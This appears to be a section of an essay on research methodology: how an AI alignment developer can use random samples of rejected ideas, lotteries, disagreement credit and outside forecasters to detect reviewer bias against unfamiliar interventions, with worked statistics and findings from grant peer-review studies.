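Most unfamiliar ideas probably fail. Boudreau and colleagues cite an estimate that companies consider more than 3,000 ideas for each commercial success. In a discussion of its own programme, AE Studio also conceded that "some approaches are neglected for a good reason".

People remember and discuss unusual interventions that worked, such as inoculation prompting, more than those that failed. Suppose researchers propose 200 unusual interventions and 3 percent of them work. Years later, researchers will remember the six successes and will have forgotten most of the 194 failures. Someone who looks only at the successes may conclude that reviewers are too conservative, even if the reviewers correctly gave each idea a 3 percent chance.

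A low forecast can also be accurate for a group of ideas even though some of them work. If 3 percent of 200 unusual ideas work and nobody can tell which ones, a forecast of 3 percent for each is unbiased, although it is far too low for the six that work. If each test costs more than 3 percent of what a success is worth, the developer is right to skip them all, even though it will miss some good ideas.

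If low forecasts for unfamiliar ideas are biased rather than correct, those ideas will do better than predicted. To find out, the developer has to test some of the ideas it would normally reject.

### Testing a random sample of rejected ideas

The developer should record a forecast for every idea, then choose the sample at random from the rejected ones. If it tested the reviewers' favourites among the rejects instead, it would learn only how ideas near the cut-off perform.

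A small sample with no successes leaves a lot of doubt. If every test is accurate and none of n ideas works, the highest success rate still consistent with the results at 95 percent confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Ideas tested, none successful | Highest plausible success rate | Cost at $1.50 per test | Cost at $1,220 per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | $7.50 | $6,100 |
| 20 | 14% | $30 | $24,400 |
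| 59 | 5% | $89 | $71,980 |
| 150 | 2% | $225 | $183,000 |

The prices are for a half-hour run on a small model and an average run of reinforcement learning on code. If a developer needs a 10 percent chance of success to justify a full test, 20 failures don't prove that it was right to reject the ideas, because even if 10 percent of them work, there is a 12 percent chance that 20 tests will find none. The evidence is weaker still if a test misses one working idea in five, which raises the upper limit on the share of ideas that work from 14 to about 17 percent after 20 failures.

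Successes can provide stronger evidence. Suppose reviewers gave each of the 20 ideas a 3 percent chance of succeeding. If they were right, and the ideas succeed or fail independently, the chance of three or more successes would be only about 2 percent. The chance of two or more would be 12 percent, so two successes could easily be luck.

Useless ideas can also pass a test by chance. If each of 20 useless ideas has a 5 percent chance of passing, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass. Requiring a second pass with new training runs reduces that chance to about 5 percent, so the developer should repeat every success this way before blaming the reviewers.

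The size of each effect is much more informative than a count of successes. In the earlier example, reviewers forecast −8 for ideas that really averaged −2. With a spread of 6 points between ideas and 3 points of noise, the average of 20 results has a standard error of

√(6² + 3²) / √20 = 1.5 points

The 6-point bias is four times the standard error, so 20 tests would almost certainly reveal it, even if few of the ideas were good enough to deploy.

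To show that unfamiliarity is the cause, the developer also has to test familiar ideas with equally low forecasts, since its reviewers may be pessimistic about everything. If it counts only successes, it would need about 140 ideas in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 5 and 15 percent. That would cost about $420 with half-hour runs but over $340,000 with reinforcement learning on code. The developer would usually need far fewer ideas if it compared measured effects instead.

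The developer also needs a definition of "unfamiliar" that doesn't depend on the results. It could adapt Boudreau and colleagues' measure by labelling each intervention with its techniques and the failure it targets, then counting the pairs of labels that haven't appeared together in the developer's records.

### A reserved share or a partial lottery

A developer can make the random sample permanent by reserving a share of its tests for rejected ideas. In the earlier case, ten of 100 ideas work, and forecasts place six of those ten among the 20 chosen for testing, leaving four among the other 80. If the developer gives two of its 20 tests to randomly chosen rejects, it replaces two ideas that have an average 30 percent chance of working with two that have a 5 percent chance. It then finds about half a working idea fewer on average, and probably loses less than that, because the developer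 can drop the two shortlisted ideas with the lowest forecasts.

In return, the developer gets evidence about ideas it would otherwise know nothing about. But at two tests per round, collecting 20 results takes ten rounds, and the reviewers or the models may have changed by then. When tests are cheap, it is better to run all 20 at once. When interventions are expensive, the developer could test them on small proxy models, though only for failures that appear in such models.

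A partial lottery is less drastic. Reviewers accept the clear favourites, reject the clearly poor ideas and draw lots among the rest. According to Research Professional News, several funders around the world have adopted some form of lottery to make their decisions less risk-averse. An independent report for UKRI, the UK's public research funder, gives another reason to use one, which is that the choice of reviewers can influence fine-grained rankings of proposals. Drawing lots between two nearly tied proposals therefore loses little.

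The weakness of a lottery is that proposals need a minimum score to enter. Boudreau and colleagues estimated that the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel ones, a difference about as large as the standard deviation of all the scores. A penalty of that size could keep an unfamiliar idea out of the lottery by pushing it below the minimum. A developer that suspects this kind of bias should either set a very low minimum or reserve some tests for ideas below it.

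### Credit for disagreement

Some researchers would give extra credit to proposals that divide reviewers. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) showed experienced biomedical scientists real research summaries with randomly assigned review scores and asked them which projects to fund. For each one-point increase in the variance of the scores, the scientists were willing to accept an average score 0.1 points lower on a nine-point scale.

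Suppose four reviewers score a proposal 9, 9, 3 and 3. The average is 6 and the variance is 9, so the proposal gets a credit of 0.9, which ranks it level with one that nearly everybody scored at about 6.9. Carson and colleagues estimated that when money is tight, using the preferences of scientists close to the subject would change about 10 percent of funding decisions, while using those of the whole sample would change about 5 percent.

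This experiment measured what scientists prefer, not whether disputed projects turn out better. If an alignment team's reviewers forecast effects, the team doesn't need a fixed credit for disputed ideas, because the value-of-information formula already gives an idea a higher value when disagreement widens its prior.

Credit for disagreement may also not go to the ideas that need it. Boudreau and colleagues found no more disagreement about highly novel proposals than about others. If four reviewers all forecast −8 for an unfamiliar reward scheme, the scheme gets no credit, even if all four share a bias.

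Reviewers may also become more negative when they compare scores. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021), 369 reviewers scored 97 medical proposals. The researchers then showed most of them made-up scores, presented as other reviewers' scores, and let them revise their own. Compared with reviewers who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by 0.76 points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45.

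The asymmetry was smaller for proposals with middling scores, which could receive either negative or positive feedback. In the simplest comparison, reviewers lowered those scores by 0.63 points after negative feedback and raised them by 0.56 after positive feedback. Discussion can still correct a misreading, so a developer needn't ban it. The developer should record each reviewer's forecast before and after the discussion, then use test results to find out which was more accurate.

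### Outside forecasters

Boudreau and colleagues' results suggest that adding people from other fields won't help unfamiliar ideas much, even though outsiders are less attached to the usual methods. Reviewers whose expertise was further from a proposal's topic gave higher scores, but there was no sign that they were especially generous to novel proposals. Adding outsiders might therefore raise every forecast without moving unfamiliar ideas up the list. The researchers also found signs that the closest experts were better at distinguishing among the strongest proposals, a skill that an all-outsider panel would lack.

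AI models are a cheap source of outside forecasts, but they may share the field's bias toward familiar methods. Chen and colleagues' agents mostly tried methods already common in the literature. A developer could ask a model to make the best case for an unfamiliar idea, but should check the model's forecasts against the same random sample used to check everyone else's.

Changing what reviewers forecast may help more. An NIH reviewer gives each proposal one overall score, which combines its risk with its possible return. *Bias in Grant Peer Review* (Bento, 2025) registered a field experiment to test whether other scoring methods can reveal aversion to risk. If an alignment team asks for the two separate forecasts that Weitzman's rule needs, a reviewer who thinks an idea is unlikely to work still has to estimate how valuable it would be if it did.

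If the random sample shows a consistent bias, the developer can also correct the forecasts directly. Suppose unfamiliar reward schemes turn out to average 6 points better than reviewers predicted, with a standard error of 1.5. Even a cautious correction of 4 points would raise a new scheme's forecast from −8 to −4. Testing the scheme would then be worth 0.71 points, more than the half point it costs, so the developer would run the test.
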